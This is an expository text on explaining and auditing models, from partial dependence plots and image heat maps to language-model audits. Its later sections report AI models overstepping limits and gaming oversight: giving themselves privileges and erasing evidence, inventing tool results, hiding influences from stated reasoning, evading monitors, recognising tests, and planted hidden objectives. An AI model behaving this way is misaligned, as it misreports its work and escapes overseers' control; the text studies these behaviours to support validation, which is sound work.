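A fault that no single explanation reveals can become obvious when a team compares several. Suppose the hospital's model adds 20 points for a patient with a lactate of 5 but only 8 points for a patient with a lactate of 9. Both explanations show that lactate raised the score, as the doctors expected, so neither stands out. The team has to compare the two to notice that the sicker patient got fewer points. Several methods make such comparisons easier, either by summarising a model's behaviour over a whole dataset or by showing what its internal parts respond to.

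### Average curves for tables

A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes with one input. To find the height of the curve at a lactate of 4, a program sets every patient's lactate to 4, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the scores:

PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*, *o*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the model, *n* is the number of patients, and *o*ᵢ stands for all the other inputs of patient *i*.

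Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, explains why this curve can mislead when inputs are correlated. Giving everyone a lactate of 4 creates patients unlike any in the training data, and flexible models are unreliable on such patients. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), moves each patient only a short distance. It divides the range of lactate into intervals, measures how much the scores of the patients in each interval change between its lower and upper edges, and adds up the average changes:

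ALE(*x*) = Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ [ *f*(*z*ₖ, *o*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *o*ᵢ) ] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to *x*. The inner sum covers the *n*ₖ patients in interval *k*, which runs from *z*ₖ₋₁ to *z*ₖ. The constant sets the curve's average to zero.

Suppose a small model uses only lactate and heart rate, which rise together. A third of patients have a heart rate of 70 and a lactate between 1 and 2, a third have 90 and between 2 and 3, and a third have 110 and between 3 and 4. The scores in bold are for combinations that real patients have.

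| Lactate | Heart rate 70 | Heart rate 90 | Heart rate 110 | Partial dependence | ALE (before centring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | 35 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | **15** | **25** | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | **30** | **40** | 28 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | **45** | 25 | 15 |

For every real patient, the score rises with lactate, and the ALE curve rises by 15 points. The partial dependence curve falls by 10 points because it includes scores for combinations of inputs that no patient has. A validator who trusted the partial dependence curve would report a fault that affects no patient currently on the wards.

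Averaging the real patients' scores at each lactate level doesn't work either, because patients with more lactate also have faster heart rates. Between lactates of 1.5 and 3.5, that average rises by 30 points, and only 10 of those points come from lactate.

In one of Apley's experiments, two inputs were almost perfectly correlated. Over 50 repetitions, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. The neural networks were nearly as accurate as the noise in the data allowed, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

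ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. With 3,000 patients and a 50-point curve, ALE takes 6,000 model runs (two per patient), while partial dependence takes 150,000 (one per patient for each point). The team chooses the number of intervals for ALE. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20.

Partial dependence is still the better choice for the ward code, because wards have no natural order and so there is no short step from one to the next. It is the swap test averaged over all patients. The unfamiliar combinations are also useful here, because renumbering the wards will create real patients who have them.

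Both curves can hide effects that cancel out. If a high temperature raises younger patients' scores by 10 points and lowers older patients' scores by 10, the average may be flat. Apley gives an example in which two inputs completely determine the output, but the partial dependence curve for each is flat. Plotting pairs of inputs reveals such effects, but the hospital would have to choose which of its 4,950 pairs to plot.

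### Surrogates that agree 95 per cent of the time

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates an opaque one. The team runs the opaque model on data from many patients, then trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the opaque model's decisions rather than what happened to the patients. This requires only the opaque model's outputs, so it works on closed models. Teams usually measure success by how often the two models agree, which is behavioural accuracy as ISO/IEC define it.

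High agreement can hide a serious fault. Suppose a tree that uses only lactate and heart rate agrees with the hospital's model on 9,500 of 10,000 patients. The model fails to raise the alarm for 120 patients who need it because of the code for their small day ward. The tree raises the alarm for all 120, so they are among the 500 disagreements. Adding a branch for the ward code to match the model would change only 1.2 per cent of the tree's decisions, so training a small tree can easily leave it out. A validator who read the tree would then see only medically sound rules, not the model's fault.

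Agreement of 95 per cent may not be impressive. If the model raises an alarm for 6 per cent of patients, a surrogate that never raises one gives the same output as the model for 94 per cent of them.

The team can learn more from the disagreements than from the tree, so it should calculate agreement separately for each ward and for scores near 50. If the day ward has 3 per cent of the patients but 24 per cent of the disagreements, the team should run a swap test for that ward.

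### Sorting heat maps into groups

Images have no columns to plot, so validators often look through heat maps one by one. Spectral relevance analysis instead sorts the maps into groups, so that people can inspect a few from each. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

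1. Make a heat map for every image of a class, such as "horse". Lapuschkin's team used an attribution method that passes the output back through the model until every pixel has a share of it.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump from one to the next suggests well-separated groups.
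5. Inspect the groups for strategies that make no sense.

They applied it to two classifiers of everyday photographs from the public PASCAL VOC collection. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image. Both were good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. Heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of some images, which contained a photographer's tag.

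About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. The test images had the same tags, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

Spectral relevance analysis found four strategies for recognising horses: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings. This is weak evidence that clustering helps, because individual heat maps had already exposed the tag. Clustering also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that engineers had added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. This is stronger evidence, because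 the researchers had missed the problem when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The method compares heat maps by position, which is why the tag formed two groups. It might miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image. It also depends on the maps being faithful, so Lapuschkin and colleagues were right to test their findings by editing the images.

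The hospital could apply the same idea to its patient table by clustering the attributions in the explanation records. Patients whose scores the ward code lowers sharply might then form a separate group, even if nobody had suspected the code's influence.

### Concepts inside a network

A heat map may show where a network's evidence lies but not what that evidence is, as with the word "portable" on X-rays. Concept-based methods search a network's internal values for recognisable things, such as a printed word. They can analyse an ordinary network after training, unlike concept bottleneck models, which developers have to build around a list of concepts.

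Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which measures whether a concept influences a class. A team could use it to test whether a network relies on the word "portable" to predict illness:

1. Collect X-rays that contain the word and a random set for comparison. In one of Kim's tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the values in one layer.
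3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction *v* at right angles to its boundary represents the concept.
4. For each X-ray *x* of an ill patient, calculate how the output for illness changes with a small step in that direction: *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*. Here *a*(*x*) is the layer's values and *h* turns them into the output.
5. Report the share of those X-rays for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

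Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction, so the team repeats the calculation with different random sets, typically 500 times, and discards the concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. A score of 0.9 means that the concept raises the output for 90 per cent of the images, but it does not show by how much.

Kim's team tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, the team measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV's scores closely matched the results. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but sometimes recognised cucumbers from the caption.

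The team then showed 50 people heat maps from two of the networks. People chose the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This comparison resembles a trial on planted faults, which makes it better evidence than most, but it covers only a few networks and one obvious shortcut.

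Kim's team applied TCAV to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. The TCAV score for grade 1 was high for a type of aneurysm that usually indicates grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. An ordinary table of errors would have shown the mistake, but TCAV also suggested a cause.

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, try to fill this gap by starting from the network's neurons. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. It then runs them through a foundation model such as CLIP, a large model that gives images and phrases with similar meanings similar vectors. The average describes the neuron:

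*ϑ* = (1/*m*) Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *F* is the foundation model and *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the cropped images. About 30 images per neuron were enough in Dreyer's tests. A validator can type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors are closest to that word. The validator can also list the concepts the network should and should not use, then inspect important neurons that match neither list.

That last step produced the most useful finding. In a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched none of the expected concepts. They responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all common in the training pictures of oxen. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. For more than half of these pictures, the network ranked "ox" among its five most likely answers. When a picture contained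 only one of the three features, the network's output for "ox" was still easy to distinguish from its output for real oxen.

Dreyer's team examined 26 more classes and found that the network used background or irrelevant features in every one, such as snow for "shovel". This shows that such features are common, but not how many errors they cause.

Another test shows why a team should check any repair. A network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, had neurons that responded to red skin, plasters and rulers. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer raised accuracy on melanomas without such artefacts from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. But adding a red tint to images of other skin conditions still reduced accuracy by over 20 per cent, probably because the remaining neurons carried some of the same information. Only retraining on images with artificial artefacts greatly reduced the problem.

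SemanticLens also needs a foundation model suited to the field. For skin images, the researchers used one trained on skin lesions. SemanticLens works less well when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, which is common in newer image networks and in language models.

### COVID-19 and the chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their networks accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

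The first dataset followed a common way of collecting training data. All 112,120 negative X-rays came from one US institution, and all 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive X-rays from negative ones. The second dataset seemed safer because both its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

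Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The outside test showed that something was wrong, and explanations helped identify the problem. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second type of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the letters and image borders too.

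They then edited real X-rays to confirm the findings. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. Moving the shoulders of another patient to the top of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

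The explanations also cast doubt on the performance that remained. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a network could use position as a shortcut even at an outside hospital. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken elsewhere, which would help wherever more men than women had the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, which is plausible but not certain, because they did not measure how much of the remaining half was due to shortcuts.

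### What a table of errors can do instead

A simple alternative to all these methods is to divide the test cases into subgroups, such as wards, age groups or types of scanner, and count the errors in each. This needs no explainer and measures harm directly. Suppose the hospital's model misses 15 per cent of deteriorating patients overall but 18 of the 40 (45 per cent) on the day ward. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the team has found a fault whatever the explanations show.

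The table can also reveal faults that look reasonable in the explanations. Older patients with a serious infection may not have a fever. If the model misses these patients because it relies on temperature, every explanation will seem medically sound, but a table broken down by age will show the missed cases.

Small subgroups limit what the table can show. If the model misses 2 of 5 patients on another ward, chance alone would produce at least that many misses about one time in six. Combining categories also produces false alarms. With 40 wards, 2 sexes, 4 age groups and 3 shifts, there are 960 subgroups, and about 48 of them would fail a 5 per cent significance test even if the model had no fault.

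The explainer's main advantage is that it can find a subgroup nobody has labelled. Before the heat maps, nobody had recorded which horse pictures had a tag, so nobody could have counted errors with and without one. The same was true of the padding around the aeroplanes and the palm trees behind the oxen.

The table can also fail to reveal a shortcut when every test case fits it. In DeGrave's first dataset, a network that recognised only the source of an X-ray would get nearly every case right, so a table by source would show excellent results for both sources. Explanations can reveal the network's reliance on the source without data from an outside hospital.

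A team can look for some shortcuts in the data without an explainer. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one COVID-19 dataset and none in three others. This method shows which shortcuts a model could use, not which ones it does use, and someone still has to specify the property to test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends checking data before development and warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

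| Method | Access it needs | What people must name first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and ALE | Outputs | The input to plot | Effects that cancel out |
| Global surrogate | Outputs | Nothing beyond the existing inputs | Faults among the disagreements |
| Spectral relevance analysis | Usually the model's internal values | Nothing | Shortcuts that move around the image |
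| TCAV | Internal values and gradients | The concept, with example images | Concepts nobody thought of |
| SemanticLens | Internal values | Nothing, although a list of concepts helps | Concepts spread over neurons with several roles |
| Subgroup table | Outputs and true outcomes | The subgroup, with a label on every case | Unlabelled groups, and shortcuts that fit every test case |

None of the studies compared a team using an explainer with a second team that searched for the same shortcuts without one. Nobody noticed the horse tag for a decade, but that is only a rough substitute for such a comparison, because probably few people were looking for it.

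The hospital should start with the subgroup table, since it already has labels for ward, age and sex. It can then use an explainer to look for subgroups that the labels do not cover. When a cluster or neuron suggests one, the team should label a few hundred cases and recount the errors. If every case fits the suspected shortcut, the count cannot test for it, and the team should edit the inputs instead, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

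## Explanations of large language models

Editing the inputs and recounting the results also works when the model writes text, but most of the earlier methods need rethinking. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by repeating this prediction. Its input has no fixed columns, so the team can't draw a curve for lactate. Its output can be any text, so the team has to define a fault before counting faults. The suspected fault is often a hidden tendency, such as agreeing with whoever seems to be in charge, which appears only in some conversations.

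Suppose the hospital wants a language model to read each patient's notes and draft a handover for the next shift, with a warning if a doctor should see the patient. The validators suspect that the model leaves out the warning when a consultant has written that the patient is fine, even if the blood results suggest otherwise.

They can start with a version of the swap test. They choose records of patients who clearly needed a doctor, delete the consultant's sentence, and run each version 30 times, because a language model can answer the same text differently each time. If the warning appears in 27 of 30 handovers without the sentence and 9 of 30 with it, the sentence suppresses warnings for that patient. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates this kind of test. One model looks for odd behaviour in another model's answers, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt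 to find the cause. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers when two values were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after they were renamed "a" and "b". Each investigation cost one or two dollars.

Prompt edits can only test causes that a person or program has proposed. An explainability component might reveal other causes, or a tendency that the test prompts never triggered. The table lists the main candidate components.

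| Candidate | What the team receives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The text the model writes before its answer | Outputs, if the supplier shows the reasoning |
| Probe | A score for one property the team has named | Internal values |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labelled features active in the model | Internal values |
| Attribution graph | A map of the steps leading to one token | The whole model |
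| Activation-describing model | A description of the model's internal state in words | Internal values |

Many hospitals would buy the model as an online service and receive only the text it generates, which rules out every candidate except stated reasoning. To use the others, a hospital would need a model with published weights or a supplier willing to give its validators access.

### Stated reasoning

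Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Validators can read it without special tools. If the reasoning behind a handover includes "the consultant is happy, so no warning is needed", the team can test whether the consultant's opinion affects the model's warnings. But the chain of thought may only be a justification, giving good reasons for an answer that the model reached in another way.

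Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint affected its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent.

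Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models and had little to do with their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the scoring method, as a second classifier gave 82.6 per cent overall for the same cases, and 98.9 per cent instead of 68.3 for one model. The hospital therefore can't rely on a published rate for its own notes, and should run a hint test on them.

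The type of hint closest to the consultant's note was a Stanford professor's opinion, which was acknowledged in the reasoning in only 53.9 per cent of cases, compared with 79.4 per cent for hints presented as leaked answers.

Buyers learn much less if they see only the final answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information, but part of the gap may exist simply because answers are shorter and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a hospital that wants to use stated reasoning should insist on receiving all of it.

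*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it plausibly each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether patient A is sicker than patient B and when asked whether B is sicker than A.

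A model's reasoning can also become less informative from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, in this case mainly by reading the chain of thought. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded detection when instructed to. These tests were mostly adversarial, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison would be less reassuring if the flags depended on the chain of thought, where Astra reveals less.

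Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language because of a change in the model's architecture. OpenAI researchers objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought, which means examining the model's internal values.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether some property is present:

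*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *p* is the estimated probability, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. The hospital could collect notes about deteriorating and stable patients, record the model's activations for each note, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe detects deterioration in a case where the handover has no warning, the model probably had the relevant information and failed to report it, rather than failing to understand the blood results. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

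Probes can detect information that a model's answers do not reveal. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined whether 11 models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. The probes generally did better than the models' own answers. For one small model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's answers were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. This matters for validation because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when tested.

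The team has to name a property before it can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder does not require this. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, and *f*ᵢ, which is usually zero, is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalises having many active features. People or another language model then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "senior doctor's opinion". If this feature were active wherever a warning was missing, the validators would have a possible cause they had not thought of. However, the label could be wrong, and the autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations.

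Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of testing them on detecting requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 examples of new kinds.

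Ordinary probes on the activations were almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of request. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give this research lower priority.

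The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before making the comparison, so the ordinary probes benefited from the discovery too. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem from the probes alone, without reading through the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

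*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the known features used to create artificial data. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the absence of a "senior doctor's opinion" feature from an autoencoder's list would be poor evidence that the model ignores senior doctors.

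### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show how one active feature led to another when the model produced a single token of output. A list of active features does not show this. To build the graph, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable stand-in built from features, run the prompt through it, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the token. They then remove the weakest links and draw the rest as a diagram.

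At the hospital, a graph for a handover without a warning might show a path from "consultant's opinion" through "patient is stable" to the words "no concerns". A weaker path might run from "rising lactate" towards a warning. The team could check the graph by suppressing the "consultant's opinion" feature in the real model and seeing whether the warning appeared.

The graph describes one token in one handover, so the validators would still have to find out how many patients the problem affects. The stand-in may also work differently from the real network, so it is essential to check the result by suppression. Attribution graphs are better suited to investigating a known failure than to searching through thousands of records.

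### Models that describe activations

Features and graphs take skill to read. Two newer methods put the model's internal state into ordinary sentences instead.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. A validator could select the consultant's opinion in the notes and ask such an oracle, "Does the model predict that this patient will get worse?" However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training on activations from models with a secret word, intended to make an oracle a better specialist, can leave it unable to report particular concepts.

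A natural language autoencoder needs no question. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, it consists of two copies of the language model under study. One learns to write a description of an activation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

‖*a* − *R*(*V*(*a*))‖²

Here *V* generates the description and *R* rebuilds the activation from it. The method assumes that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain the same information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that repeating the original text word for word could also make this possible, but would give a validator no new information.

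The researchers tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model does not report. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work out facts about a writer or text, such as the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A validation team might therefore get the same information by giving the text to a better model, without access to activations.

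In another test, they gave the model clerical tasks that required a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing this. The hospital's model might similarly report a normal blood test when the link to the laboratory was down. Some descriptions of the activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model was representing the result as fake. The scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to rank versions of the method.

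The descriptions also contain many false claims. A short final phase of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training did not always help, and some abilities useful for auditing got worse. Describing every token of a long record also takes too much computation, so a team must either choose which tokens to describe or average the activations over a passage. Averaging helped reveal invented results, which affected a whole passage, but hid information concentrated in one place.

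### Audits of models with planted tendencies

To test whether these methods help investigators, researchers train a model to have a hidden tendency and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but with only four teams, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

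Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the experiment many times. They planted 14 tendencies in models, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they are wrong. They taught each tendency through either documents describing it or example conversations, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigator tried each set of tools 16 times on every model, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

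| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Many varied requests to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools work from the model's outputs and use a second model to write the varied prompts. They also require control over the exact text the first model receives, which an online service may not offer.

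Tools that used internal values helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but in one case they pointed the investigator towards AI policy, and it then identified a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With the best prompting tools, the investigator identified the same bias in 15 runs.

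Good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Some investigators ignored useful tools, and others followed false leads, such as faults that the "more honest" models reported but did not have. The investigators were all instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so human experts or stronger models might make better use of internal evidence.

The tendency most like the one the hospital suspects was deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts, which cover longer conversations, although Petri slightly reduced success overall. The hospital should therefore choose its tool according to the tendency it suspects rather than the overall ranking.

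An audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a tendency is absent. Suppose the hospital initially puts the probability of a tendency at 50 per cent and uses the best tool, which finds 58 per cent of planted tendencies. Even if the tool never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability only to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 1), or 30 per cent. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a clean result would lower the probability only to 44 per cent.

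Planted tendencies may also make some tools look better than they are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits by prompting succeeded more often on models that readily voiced their planted bias (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) found that asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method when the model explained itself faithfully. When its explanations were misleading or absent, gradient-based attribution performed notably well among the internal methods.

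Karvonen's prompt-editing study used behaviour that arose naturally instead of planted tendencies. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and the result held with predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions made that link explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

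For the hospital, a description that mentions both the consultant and the missing warning therefore only suggests that the consultant's sentence caused the omission. Running the prompt without that sentence would show whether it did for that patient. The study tested only prediction, so the tools might still help an auditor think of an edit to try.

### Developers' own assessments in 2026

Developers have begun to use these methods before releasing a model, and describe the results in a system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

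Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, natural language autoencoders exposed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so nobody could have found this by reading them.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal activity presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, also lists sparse autoencoder features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The model's actions were worrying in themselves, and the descriptions made an innocent motive, such as routine tidying, less likely.

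Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, places its analyses of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". Its summary of the alignment findings relies on behavioural evidence. The model had the best results of any Anthropic model so far in an automated audit, and monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. The internal analyses therefore serve as a check on the behavioural results.

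Independent checking of Opus 5 is limited, since Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model, and the card lists its alignment tests with the behavioural audit, separately from the internal analyses. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which is not independent because Anthropic develops Claude. A hospital cannot repeat the internal analyses without the model's weights, so it should treat those analyses as the supplier's evidence.

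Much of the research on these tools, including AuditBench and the prompt-editing study, also comes from people at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. Both reported disappointing results for methods that Anthropic uses, which makes those results more credible.

### Whether a release decision should rely on internal methods

Behavioural tests can show that a safeguard failed without showing why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a threat in a prompt that gets past a safeguard. The test alone does not show which part of the model is responsible or how to fix it, so developers may block that one threat and leave the weakness in place. Another reason to look inside the model is that some models can recognise tests. OpenAI has also found that reasoning can become less revealing from one version to the next.

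The argument against relying on internal methods is that nobody knows how often they err on naturally occurring faults in the models hospitals would buy. Their descriptions include false claims, autoencoders miss features, and prompting outperformed internal tools in AuditBench. A supplier could also report only the internal findings that suit it, and few buyers could challenge the selection.

The force of these arguments depends on whether an internal method finds a problem. If it finds signs that the model defers to consultants, the team can test for this with prompt edits, and a false lead takes a few hours to rule out. If it finds nothing, the team has no result to test, and an error could reach the wards. An internal finding is therefore a good reason to delay a release for more testing, but the absence of findings is not a good reason to approve one.

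| Candidate | Producing leads | Corroborating a test result | Supporting a claim that a fault is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the reasoning does well in a hint test on the hospital's notes | No |
| Probe | Only about the property it was trained on | Yes, if it works on new kinds of text | No, because the model may not use what the probe detects, or may use something else |
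| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, including flaws in the data | Weakly | No |
| Attribution graph | Yes, about a single output | Yes, if suppressing the feature changes the output | No |
| Activation-describing model | Yes | Weakly, because of false claims | No |

The hospital can support a limited claim that the behaviour is absent by testing for it directly. Suppose it randomly draws 300 records in which a consultant was reassuring but the patient needed a doctor. It generates 30 handovers from each record with the consultant's sentence and 30 without, or 18,000 in total. If the sentence makes no material difference in any record, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it suppresses warnings in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar records. The result would not cover other ways of expressing the same opinion, or the supplier's next version of the model.

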